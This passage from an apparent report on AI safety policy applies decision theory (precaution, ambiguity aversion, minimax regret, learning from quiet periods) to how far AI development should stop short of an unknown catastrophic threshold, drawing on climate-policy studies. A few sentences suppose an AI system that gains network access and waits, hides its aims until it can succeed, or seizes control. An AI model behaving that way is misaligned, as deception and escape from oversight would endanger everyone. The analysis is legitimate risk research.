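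In this example, the widest proportionate margin is the one at which the chance of having crossed the threshold equals the chance of ruin from stopping. If stopping were perfectly safe, a halt at level 0 would satisfy consistency. If stopping carried a 20% chance of ruin, developers could not justify a halt before level 2. Setting the margin this way accounts for the dangers of stopping, but it requires the probabilities that many people hoped precaution would let them avoid.

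### A legal duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Precaution appears in treaties on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity and hazardous chemicals, and they contend that it has become a general principle of law that applies beyond the environment. They combine this principle with the right to life, which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets as requiring states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away.

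Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so the obligation would fall on governments and would cover harm that companies on their territory cause abroad. Governments would have to assess the danger and set up licensing and supervision.

Courts have given this argument only partial support. In 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. But a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to life in cases about protecting particular people from attack, although it has been less strict about dangerous industrial activities.

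The argument is weakest on the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want governments to keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understand the potential harm, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. A check before sale could also come too late, because the danger that worries MIRI begins once a developer has trained the system.

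The law permits a wide safety margin more clearly than it requires one. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists. A government could use similar reasoning to defend strict limits on AI. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, so a court that accepted their whole argument would have no particular stopping point to enforce.

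### Allowing for dangers that nobody has listed

Decision theorists usually begin with a complete list of the possible states of the world. Dominitz and Manski add a *residual state*, which stands for everything the list leaves out. They give each state a *degree of membership* from 0 to 1, which expresses how fully the decision-maker considers it possible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so a developer can take unforeseen dangers more seriously without taking the listed ones less seriously.

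Nobody can say exactly what an option would be worth in the residual state, which nobody has described, so Dominitz and Manski ask only for limits on how much better the safe option would be there than the risky one. They treat the precautionary principle as the assumption that the safe option would do at least as well in that state, and possibly much better.

Let m be the residual state's degree of membership, and let the safe option's advantage in that state lie between L and U. Let A be the risky option's total advantage across the listed states, with each state weighted by its membership. A decision-maker who maximises the weighted total should:

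- choose the safe option if m × L ≥ A
- choose the risky option if m × U ≤ A

If A lies between m × L and m × U, the weighted total does not rank the options. Minimax regret still ranks them, and it favours the safe option if m × U is at least as large as the greatest weighted regret that choosing it could cause in any listed state.

Suppose a developer has listed only one state, in which advancing by one unit works as planned and raises the world's value from 100 to 120. This state has full membership, so A and the greatest regret from staying put are both 20. In the residual state, staying put would be better by 50 to 100.

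| Membership of the residual state | Weighted total | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Advance | Advance |
| 0.3 | No ranking | Stay |
| 0.5 | Stay | Stay |

The developer still has to choose the degree of membership, and no experiment can measure it. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers can supply these numbers and find them useful.

The result also depends on whether stopping can cause bad surprises too. If it can, advancing might turn out better in the residual state, which makes L negative. The weighted total then never favours the safe option. Minimax regret can still favour it, but only if the worst surprise from advancing is at least as bad as the worst from stopping.

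Anyone who wants a margin against unknown dangers has to compare the unknown dangers of halting development with those of continuing it. The comparison favours a short halt, because people would go on living with models they already know, while a much stronger system would create conditions that nobody has experienced. This argument weakens the longer a halt lasts, because the world around it becomes less familiar.

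## Deciding when the probabilities are not trusted

Expected value requires a single prior, and maximin uses no probabilities. Many people who think about AI can rule out some priors about where the threshold lies but can't settle on one. Decision theorists have developed exact rules for this situation based on *ambiguity aversion*, which means giving extra weight to less favourable priors.

### Ellsberg's urns

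Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black. The other has an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100, and the rest are black. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if they draw it. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but most prefer to draw from the known urn, whether they are betting on red or black.

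No single probability explains both choices. Someone who avoids betting on red in the unknown urn because it seems less than 50% likely should think black is more than 50% likely, and should want to bet on black there. Ellsberg adds that many people still choose the known urn when it has only 49 red balls, so they accept slightly worse odds to know what the odds are. The same pattern has appeared in many later experiments.

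Ellsberg concludes that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to the prizes and the likelihoods. Ambiguity is high when the evidence is thin, unreliable or conflicting. Ellsberg names research and development as a likely case, and evidence about the AI threshold has all three faults.

### Three rules for several priors

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known rule, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every prior in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Maximin, despite the similar name, compares the worst single outcome of each option. In the urn example, a bet on either red or black from the unknown urn has a lowest expected value of zero, because the urn may contain no balls of that color. Either bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50.

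A weighted version also counts the most favourable prior. If α is the weight on the worst case, an option's score is

α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

Ellsberg had proposed a similar rule that mixes the lowest figure with the expected value under the decision-maker's best estimate. The less confidence the decision-maker has in that estimate, the more weight they put on the lowest figure. Ellsberg objected to using the lowest figure alone because doing so ignores probability judgements supported by evidence.

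The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses every prior in the set. Each prior i has a weight qᵢ and gives an option an expected value Vᵢ, and the option's score is

q₁ × φ(V₁) + q₂ × φ(V₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected value with the priors averaged into one. If φ flattens as V rises, a bad result under one prior lowers the score by more than an equally large good result under another raises it. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maxmin.

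### When the range itself is unknown

Suppose the developer in the ten-unit example accepts an even prior but doubts that the range is ten units long. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next N units, and N could be anything from 4 to 20. For a given N, the expected value of stopping at level x is (100 + 20x)(1 − x/N), which is highest at x = N/2 − 2.5, or at x = 0 if that number is negative.

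| Rule | Stopping level | Chance of ruin if N = 4 | Chance of ruin if N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, N = 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value, N = 10 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Expected value, N = 20 | 7.5 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal weight on the worst and best priors | 0.83 | 21% | 4% |
| Ellsberg's rule, half weight on a best estimate of N = 10 | 0.36 | 9% | 2% |
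| Smooth model, φ logarithmic | 0.67 | 17% | 3% |
| Smooth model, φ much more curved | 0.29 | 7% | 1% |

Maxmin stops at 0 because every higher level has its lowest expected value when N is 4, and with a range that short, the expected value falls from the first step. With equal weight on N = 4 and N = 20, the score is 100 + 5x − 3x², which peaks at about x = 0.83. The two smooth rows also weight these two priors equally. In the last row, φ has a curvature coefficient of 10, on a scale where the logarithm has a coefficient of 1.

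An expected-value maximiser who thought the two ranges equally likely would also stop at 0.83. Most of the reduction from 2.5 therefore comes from giving weight to the short range. Ambiguity aversion accounts only for the further reduction from 0.83 to 0.67 or 0.29.

The weighted rule also has an undesirable jump. As α falls from one half, the stopping level rises gradually to about 2, then jumps to 7.5 when α is roughly 0.3. If N is 4, any level beyond 4 means certain ruin, so going further can't make the worst case any worse. A developer who gives the worst case little weight therefore does best to ignore it and plan only for the long range.

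### Who may add a prior to the set

Under maxmin, the stopping level depends only on the shortest range that the developer takes seriously.

| Shortest range in the set | Maxmin stopping level |
|---|---|
| 5 units or fewer | 0 |
| 6 units | 0.5 |
| 10 units | 2.5 |
| 14 units | 4.5 |

The longest range has no effect on the stopping level, whether it is 20 units or 2,000. If ninety-nine advisers propose ranges of ten units or more and one proposes four, that one adviser lowers the stopping level from 2.5 to 0. Equal weighting gives optimists the same power. If somebody persuades the developer to extend the longest range from 20 units to 40, the stopping level rises from 0.83 to 17.5.

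The smooth model limits this power by giving each prior a weight, but a prior with a small weight can still have a large effect. A developer who was sure that N is 20 would stop at 7.5. With a weight of 1% on N = 4 and a logarithmic φ, the stopping level falls to 3.8. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the developer will not enter a region where any prior makes ruin certain.

Disputes about the margin are therefore largely about which priors belong in the set. Ellsberg's test excludes a prior if the available information lets the decision-maker confidently rule it out. This works for urns, where a few draws eliminate the extreme mixtures. For AI it eliminates very little, because nobody has observed anything beyond the frontier. The test can't exclude a range of four units, or of a tenth of a unit.

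Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give a reason to keep the set of priors wide. They argue that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one prior. Ruling out a nearby threshold is a strong assumption. But if the set includes every prior that nobody can disprove, maxmin always stops at 0, just as maximin does, and evidence has almost no influence on the decision.

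Under a workable standard, a prior would need more support than the fact that nobody can refute it. Anyone who proposes that the threshold may lie within four units should have to explain what a system at that level could do that present systems can't, and how that could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Anyone who wants to exclude the short range, or include a very long one, should have to explain what would keep the intervening systems safe. A company that profits from advancing should not decide alone which explanations are good enough.

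### How far ambiguity changes climate policy

Climate economists have included ambiguity aversion in models of tipping points, which shows how large its effect can be when the priors have a definite source. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) find that it can change the best policy in two ways, because cutting emissions changes the probability of tipping and also has different effects before and after the tipping point. In their model, ambiguity aversion raises the best tax on carbon dioxide "only by a small amount". An earlier version, *Tipping points and ambiguity in IAMs*, found that the possibility of a tipping point matters more for the cost of carbon than ambiguity about the temperature that triggers it.

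*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, by Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, takes its priors from other researchers' interviews with 12 climate scientists about how likely warming was to shut down a major Atlantic current. For 4°C of warming by 2100, three put the probability at 40% or more. Three others gave it no chance even at 6°C, and one did not answer. Berger and colleagues treat each scientist's answers as a separate prior, weight them equally, and apply the smooth model within DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In their analysis, a shutdown permanently reduces world output by an extra 20%.

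| Assumptions | CO₂ emitted, 2010–2100 | Cost of a tonne of CO₂ in 2015 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 3,813 billion tonnes | $17.7 | 3.1°C |
| Possible shutdown, no ambiguity aversion | 3,230 billion tonnes | $20.8 | 2.89°C |
| Possible shutdown, strong ambiguity aversion | 3,096 billion tonnes | $21.5 | 2.84°C |

Allowing for a shutdown cuts emissions by 15%, and strong ambiguity aversion cuts them by a further 4%. (Both rows with a shutdown assume mild risk aversion.) Nearly all of the second effect comes from the pattern of the scientists' disagreement. They roughly agree that the danger is small if warming is slight but disagree widely about the danger if warming is severe, so cutting emissions also reduces the ambiguity. If they disagreed more as emissions fell, ambiguity aversion could favour *weaker* cuts.

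Beliefs about the AI threshold can have the same pattern. At level 1, the chance of ruin is 25% if N is 4 and 5% if N is 20. At level 3, it is 75% or 15%. Stopping at level 1 avoids most of this disagreement, so ambiguity aversion favours a wider margin. But people also disagree about what a halt would cost and what other dangers it would prolong, and aversion to that ambiguity favours continuing. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a model with both effects. Aversion to ambiguity about climate damage makes the optimal emissions cut larger, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting makes it smaller.

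Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, use a form of maxmin and find that ambiguity aversion raises the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon by 65% to 83%. They suggest two reasons why Lemoine and Traeger find only a small effect. Their own model separates dislike of risk from willingness to shift consumption over time, and its ambiguity concerns climate damage directly, whereas Lemoine and Traeger's affects damage only through the climate system. They also measure the harm done by emissions under current policy, which differs from the best carbon tax. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, finds an increase of 12% to 50%, but this compares uncertainty about tipping points with complete information about them, so it does not isolate ambiguity aversion.

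An 83% increase in the cost of carbon is a strong reason to cut emissions faster, but it justifies much less than the complete stop that maxmin produces in the ten-unit example. These studies fall far short of showing that deep uncertainty by itself justifies a halt.

However, the studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect when the loss is total. Berger and colleagues found that raising ambiguity aversion from zero to a high level lowered the best level of emissions by 1.3% when a shutdown reduced output by 10%, by 8.1% when it reduced output by 20%, and by 19.8% when it reduced output by 30%. The severity of the loss matters just as much in the ten-unit example, where even a developer certain that N was 4 would never stop if crossing the threshold destroyed only a fifth of the world's value. Maxmin's wide margin depends on the loss being total as well as on the short range being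 in the set.

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Ellsberg imagines an exasperated critic who tells the cautious person that the overall probabilities already include the worst possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. The cautious person replies that a best guess is fine for betting pennies, but that when the stakes are high, it is sensible to choose an option that does tolerably well across the whole range of reasonable priors.

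The reply is a good one when protecting against a wrong estimate lowers expected value only slightly. For example, a developer whose best estimate is N = 10 could stop at 0.83 instead of 2.5. If the estimate is right, the earlier stop lowers expected value by between 5 and 6, from 112.5 to about 107. If N is really 4, it raises expected value by about 36, from about 56 to 92.

Another objection is that people can remove the ambiguity themselves. In some experiments by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, students could choose the colour as well as the urn. A student could therefore flip a coin to pick the colour and have an exactly 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever its contents. This works because red and black are interchangeable, but a developer cannot use a coin flip to exchange a nearby threshold for a distant one.

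The more serious objection to ambiguity aversion is that it leads people to abandon their own plans and refuse free information. Suppose the developer knows that N is either 4 or 20, with equal probability. There is no ambiguity yet, and the best plan is to stop at 0.83, for an expected value of about 102. Now somebody offers a free study that will report "near" or "far". Nobody knows how reliable it is, and it could be anything from always right to always wrong.

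The chance that N is 4 could now be anything from 0% to 100%, whichever word the study reports. A developer who uses maxmin will therefore drop the plan and stay at 0, where the world is worth 100. Anyone who foresees this would give up as much as 2 units of value to avoid seeing the study. An expected-value maximiser who thought the study as likely to be wrong as right would ignore it and stop at 0.83.

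Some defenders of maxmin apply the worst case separately at each stage, so that the early plan already matches the later choice. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen use a recursive rule of this kind. In the example, the rule removes the change of plan only by making the developer stay at 0 from the outset, as though the probability that N is 4 could be 1. This contradicts the evidence, because the developer knows that the probability is one half.

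Others, including Berger and colleagues, reply that it is not irrational to break the rules of expected value under deep uncertainty, when one has no good basis for a prior. They may be right, but a developer who foresees a bad change of plan still has a reason to prevent it.

A better solution is to commit to the plan in advance. A developer committed to stopping at 0.83 whatever the study's result loses nothing by reading it. The problem also disappears when the study's reliability has a known minimum. If the study is right at least 80% of the time, the developer can plan to stay at 0 after "near" and go to 7.5 after "far". This plan's expected value is at least 112.5, compared with 102 without the study, and the maxmin rule still selects the same levels after the result is known. Developers who use an ambiguity-averse rule should therefore decide before each major safety test how each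 possible result would change the stopping level, and how reliable the test must be before any result changes it.

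## Minimising the largest possible regret

Minimax regret requires no prior, so it appeals to people who distrust every available prior. It compares each stopping level with the best choice a developer could have made knowing the threshold's location.

The *regret* of a choice is how much less it yields than the best choice would have, given where the threshold is. Suppose a developer in the ten-unit example stops at level 4. If the threshold is at 9, the world is worth 180 but could have been worth almost 280, so the regret is about 100. If the threshold is at 3, the world is worth nothing but could have been worth almost 160, so the regret is about 160. The rule is to choose the level whose largest possible regret is smallest.

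The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could make people act as if they knew nothing, however many experiments they ran. The economist Manski (2019) agrees in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Someone who uses maximin to choose between two medical treatments ignores the results of a trial. Under minimax regret, the choice after a balanced trial is usually close to picking the treatment that did better. Manski also values regret as a measure of how much people lose by not knowing the truth. A choice with a small maximum regret is nearly the best one whatever the truth is.

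Regret also removes costs that the decision doesn't affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives the example of British planners deciding how many power stations to build. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever the planners decide. Under maximin, that expensive future could determine the decision, even if the number of power stations made little difference in it. Regret compares the options within each future, so the infrastructure cost cancels out.

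### The answer for the ten-unit example

The regret from stopping too early is largest when the threshold is at the far end of the range. Stopping at level x then gives up 20(10 − x). The regret from crossing the threshold is largest when it was just before the stopping level, because the developer could have kept almost everything achieved by then. That regret is 100 + 20x.

| Stopping level | Largest regret from stopping too early | Largest regret from crossing | Larger of the two |
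|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | None | 200 |
| 1 | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| 2.5 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| 6 | 80 | 220 | 220 |

The first regret falls as development advances and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

20(10 − x) = 100 + 20x, which gives x = 2.5

Minimax regret leaves a margin of 7.5 unused units, the same as expected value with an even prior. The stopping level is the same under all three priors, but the probability of having crossed the threshold is 25% under the even prior, 44% under the early prior and 6% under the late one.

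The two rules agree only because every unit adds the same value. If v(x) is the value of level x, the regrets are equal when v(10) − v(x) = v(x), or v(x) = v(10) / 2. To minimise the largest regret, the developer therefore advances until the world is worth half of what it could be worth at level 10. The expected-value rule depends instead on how much value the next small step would add.

| How value grows over the ten units | Minimax regret | Expected value, even prior |
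|---|---|---|
| By 20 per unit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| By 20% of the current value per unit | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| By 200 in total, most of it early (with the square root of the level) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

If progress speeds up growth, as many people expect of AI, minimax regret can therefore be the less cautious of the two rules.

Minimising the largest regret also treats two very different outcomes as equally bad. At level 2.5, a regret of 150 can mean living in a world worth 150 that might have been worth 300, or losing everything in a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the second is worse has to give the catastrophe a value below zero. If that value is −100, the stopping level falls to 0.

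A ceiling on the benefits has the same effect. In Jones's model with γ = 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the greatest possible utility. Staying put could forgo at most one seventh of that maximum, while a fatal advance would lose at least six sevenths. Minimax regret, like maximin, therefore rules out any advance that might be fatal, however small the chance of catastrophe. It can thus require a very wide margin, but here that result depends on the assumed ceiling.

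### The most hopeful case

Suppose somebody persuades the developer that the threshold could be up to 20 units away. The far end is now worth 500, so the developer should advance until the world is worth 250, at level 7.5. If the range is actually ten units, advancing that far carries a 75% chance of ruin under the even prior. Extending the range to 40 units moves the stopping level to 17.5.

Under minimax regret, a single adviser who proposes a long range can push development forward, just as one who proposes a short range can stop it under maxmin. A company that wants to advance need only show that development could continue safely and profitably for a long way, not that this is likely. Minimax regret therefore cannot support a wide safety margin unless something else limits the optimistic cases.

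Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. When planners choose n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer if the regrets have a suitable shape. A stopping level is one quantity, so two scenarios are enough. In the ten-unit example, these are a threshold at the far end and one just before the stopping level. Planners who adopt the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead make an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios.

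One remedy, used by Dominitz and Manski, is to give far-fetched scenarios less weight by multiplying the regret in each state by its degree of membership. Suppose thresholds in the first ten units have full membership and those in the next ten have a membership of one half. The stopping level then falls from 7.5 to 3.3. If the membership of the distant thresholds is below about 0.43, they no longer affect the choice and the developer stops at 2.5. This limits the influence of optimists, but the developer must now defend the weights, which are as hard to check as probabilities.

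### Options that nobody chooses

The answer also depends on which options are available. Suppose the developer in the ten-unit example can stop only at certain levels.

| Levels on the list | Largest regret at 0 | At 4 | At 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 and 6 | 120 | 100 | 180 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 80 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | – | 40 | 180 | 4 |
| 0 and 6 | 120 | – | 100 | 6 |

With all three levels available, the developer chooses 4. If a treaty then bans level 6, which the developer had already rejected, the developer switches to 0, because stopping there now gives up at most 80 instead of 120. The pairwise choices also form a cycle, with 0 chosen over 4, 4 over 6, and 6 over 0.

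The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must ignore rejected options. A rule should be judged by whether it leaves people worse off, and when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some.

That is a fair defence of a planner who works from a fixed list, but it is weaker when interested parties help to write the list. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the cheapest in even one scenario, somebody can make it win by adding a new option that nobody will choose. This worries them because public bodies use the rule to choose between companies' projects. Britain's National Grid has used it to decide each year which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. Part of the rule's appeal is that a fixed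 procedure looks free of favouritism. An AI company could exploit the same weakness by adding a spectacular but distant level of development to the list.

Adding an option does not always change the choice among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds its version of the rule on a milder condition, under which a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good. A distant level affects the stopping point only if it would be the best choice for some possible location of the threshold. Regulators can therefore concentrate on whether such a level is achievable and what it would be worth. But they cannot keep the rule and remove its dependence on rejected options. Anderson and Zachary prove that any continuous regret-based rule that ignores such options is equivalent to maximising expected value with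 some set of probabilities.

### Regret and climate policy

Economists have applied minimax regret to how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combine six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, and treat each of the 42 combinations as possibly correct. A low discount rate gives more weight to the future, so it favours early and deep cuts. The paper compares 43 policies: the best policy for each combination, and doing nothing.

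The analysis covers nine sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, and minimax regret selects a policy built on a 2% discount rate in all nine. In seven of them, warming peaks below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model is correct.

Minimising the largest possible regret favours the low discount rate, because doing too little could cost far more than doing too much. With middling assumptions and a 5% discount rate, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the total value of future world output, compared with 0.51% under the best policy. At a 1% rate, doing nothing costs 42%, compared with 3.5%. The regret from doing nothing is therefore about 0.3 percentage points at the 5% rate and more than 38 at the 1% rate.

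DeCanio and colleagues suggest the rule could also help people with different values agree, because it limits how far the policy falls short of anyone's ideal. This argument is easier to accept for climate policy than for AI. In the ten-unit example, someone who believes the threshold is at level 2 would have to accept a stopping level of 2.5, which they would expect to destroy everything.

Their model has no hidden threshold either. Damage rises smoothly with the square of the temperature increase, so a slightly mistaken policy has only slightly worse results. Manski (2026) adds in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* that the study left out uncertainty about future emissions without new policies and about the form of the cost and damage functions. It also did not account for how costs fall on different people. Dominitz and Manski warn that the results are too optimistic if warming could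 exceed the forecasts of every existing model. The study supports strong cuts in emissions, but it offers little guidance on how much room to leave before a sudden and total loss.

### Dividing compute before anyone knows how safety research works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret directly to AI. In the paper's model, an AI company divides its computing power between research to make models more capable, research to make them safer, and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and from Gan's own assumptions, not from measurements.

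A regulator must fix the three shares before learning how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether its benefits grow with total computing power. In some, the danger continues after the 18 months, or safety research also makes models more capable (spillover). In every case, the chosen shares must not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce the services customers receive during the 18 months by more than 11.5%. Regret is the chance of catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the chance under the best fixed shares for the true case, measured in percentage points.

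| | If computing power freed at the end can serve customers | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 41% |
| Safety research | 14.5% | 14% |
| Customers | 35.5% | 45% |
| Largest regret | 5.90 points | 4.86 points |
| Largest regret without spillover | 0.00 points | 0.15 points |

In the first case, customers pay for the extra safety research. They would lose a lot from a delay, because they receive much more computing power once capability research is finished. In the second case they get no such increase, so they lose less if capability research slows.

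Almost all the regret comes from spillover. In the spillover cases, a unit of computing power used for safety research advances capability up to a fifth as much as a unit used for capability research. The chosen shares then delay progress less and cost customers less than the regulator had allowed for, and a regulator who knew this would have used the difference for more safety research. Without spillover, the regulator knows in advance which shares are affordable, and their ranking hardly changes with the productivity of safety research. Finding out whether spillover exists would reduce the largest regret in the first case from 5.90 points to zero, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

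A choice with a small regret can still be very dangerous. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the chosen shares in the first case have zero regret because no permitted alternative does better, but they leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. Gan also points out that measuring regret in probabilities makes differences near certainty look small. In this scenario, the chosen shares raise the chance of survival from about 0.02% at full speed to 0.75%, but this counts as a difference of less than one percentage point.

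The results also depend on the list of options. Every permitted division of computing power takes development to the same final level, no more than 12 months late. Stopping earlier is not on the list, so the regulator can have almost no regret about how it divided the computing power even if the right decision was to halt.

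## Revising the margin after steps that caused no disaster

AI developers have gone well past the levels that worried people a few years ago, and no catastrophe has followed. Many people take this as a reason to narrow the margin. How good a reason it is depends mainly on how quickly a catastrophe would become apparent.

Suppose that crossing the threshold would cause disaster at once. A developer in the ten-unit example who reaches level 4 safely then knows that the threshold is not in the first four units. Under the even prior, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the other six, so the chance of crossing it in the next unit has risen from one in ten to one in six. The threshold is still as likely to be near 5 as near 9.

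Survival does count in favour of people who expected a distant threshold. Suppose the developer began by giving equal weight to two advisers, one with the early prior and one with the late prior. The early prior gave a 36% chance of reaching level 4 safely and the late prior gave 84%, so the second adviser should now get a weight of 70%. The next step has still become more dangerous, because the average of the two priors is the even prior, under which the hazard has risen to one in six.

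### One step or none

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, calls learning from steps that caused no disaster "affirmative learning", because such steps only confirm that the present level is safe. For example, people who have seen many balloons burst know roughly which sizes are safe, but the balloon they are inflating gives no sign of when it will burst. Nobody has seen AI development cross a catastrophic threshold, so there are no earlier cases from which to estimate a safe level.

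Diekert's main example is an underground reservoir that seawater will ruin if people draw too much from it in a year. A single user should increase the amount once, at the start, or never. As with Johari and Schmit's app notifications, smaller steps are no safer and only delay the benefits. If keeping the amount unchanged is the best choice this year, it is also the best choice next year, because the user learns nothing from a year without an increase.

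Diekert also finds that the step should be smaller when the present level is more valuable. For example, a reservoir might hold 100 units, with the threshold equally likely to be at any level. The user values water at the square root of its amount and counts each year as worth 80% of the year before.

| Yearly use already shown to be safe | Best increase |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 30.8 units |
| 30 units | 9.2 units |
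| 38.5 units or more | None |

In this model, each successful step leaves the user with more to lose and less to gain, which weakens the case for taking another. People often do the opposite and treat a good safety record as permission to go further.

Small steps are useful if the damage depends on how far a step overshoots the threshold. Diekert shows that several steps can then be better than one, if the damage rises steeply enough with the overshoot. AI might fit this description if people could still contain a system that was only just capable of seizing control. It would not fit if that system could quickly improve itself, because a small overshoot would soon become a large one.

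### When a catastrophe takes time to appear

Liski and Salanié separate the moment that triggers a catastrophe from the moment it happens, using the image of a skater who may hear the ice crack some time before it gives way. In their model, the decision-maker can't hear the crack. For example, the Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which it will eventually melt, and nobody would know yet. AI could have similar delays if a system gained access to important computer networks long before it used that access.

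Suppose that a step had a 20% chance of triggering a catastrophe, and that the delay averages two years, with the same chance of ending in every month. If the step did trigger a catastrophe, the probability of two quiet years is about 37%. If it did not, quiet is certain. The chance that a catastrophe is on its way is therefore

(0.20 × 0.37) / (0.20 × 0.37 + 0.80) ≈ 8%

Two quiet years are good news, but how good depends on the average delay.

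| Average delay | Chance, after two quiet years, that the step triggered a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5% |
| 2 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 17% |
| 50 years | 19% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI. If delays averaging six months and ten years are equally plausible, the chance that the threshold has already been crossed is between 9% and 10% after two years without a disaster. Nearly all of that chance comes from the longer delay, because two years without a disaster mostly rule out the shorter one.

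The calculation also assumes that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to strike in any month, an assumption Liski and Salanié make to keep the mathematics manageable. It would not hold for an AI system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to succeed. No catastrophe would occur before that point whether or not the danger was real, so the months without one would leave the 20% unchanged.

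### The legacy of fast progress

Liski and Salanié define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If F(x) is the original probability that the threshold lies at or below the highest level reached, and p is the original probability of getting this far without a catastrophe, then

legacy = 1 − (1 − F(x)) / p

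When catastrophes are immediate, p equals 1 − F(x) and the legacy is zero. When they are delayed, the legacy depends on the path taken as well as the level reached. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two histories that end at the same level. In one, most of the advance happened long ago, so any catastrophe it triggered would probably have appeared by now. In the other, most of the advance was recent, so survival is almost no evidence that it was safe.

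The table applies this to developers who have reached level 4 of the ten-unit example at a steady pace, with the even prior and an average delay of two years.

| Time taken to reach level 4 | Legacy on arrival | Legacy after two quiet years at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 40% | 20% |
| 1 year | 34% | 16% |
| 4 years | 22% | 10% |
| 10 years | 12% | 5% |

All four developers ran the same 40% risk of crossing the threshold. The slower ones were not safer, but more of any trouble they had caused would have come to light by the time they reached the same level. This matters for AI because progress may be speeding up. If AI-driven research doubles the pace from one unit a year to two, the legacy on reaching level 4 rises from 22% to 30%. A company that points to its clean record is then relying on weaker evidence.

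### Carry on or pull back

A large legacy can support opposite policies. Liski and Salanié find that the right one depends on whether pulling back would reduce the damage from a catastrophe that is already on its way. In the case where development only ever advances, it should stop when

gain from another unit = k × [(1 − legacy) × hazard × damage + legacy × extra damage per unit]

The first term in the brackets is the danger of triggering a catastrophe. The second is the danger of making one worse by being at a higher level when it happens. The factor k is slightly below 1 because people discount later losses. With an average delay of two years and a discount rate of 5% a year, k is about 0.91.

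If the catastrophe destroys everything whatever the level, pulling back saves nothing and only gives up benefits in the meantime. A larger legacy is then a reason to be *less* cautious, because the catastrophe may be coming anyway and people might as well enjoy what they can. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism and show that it can be rational.

In the ten-unit example, fatalism changes little. With the delay and discount rate above, a developer who can advance instantly should stop at level 3.0 instead of 2.5, partly because later losses count for less. A developer already at level 4 should go further only if the legacy is above 80%, and under the even prior it can't be more than 40% at that level. "It is probably too late" is therefore a poor argument for racing ahead unless the speaker is close to certain.

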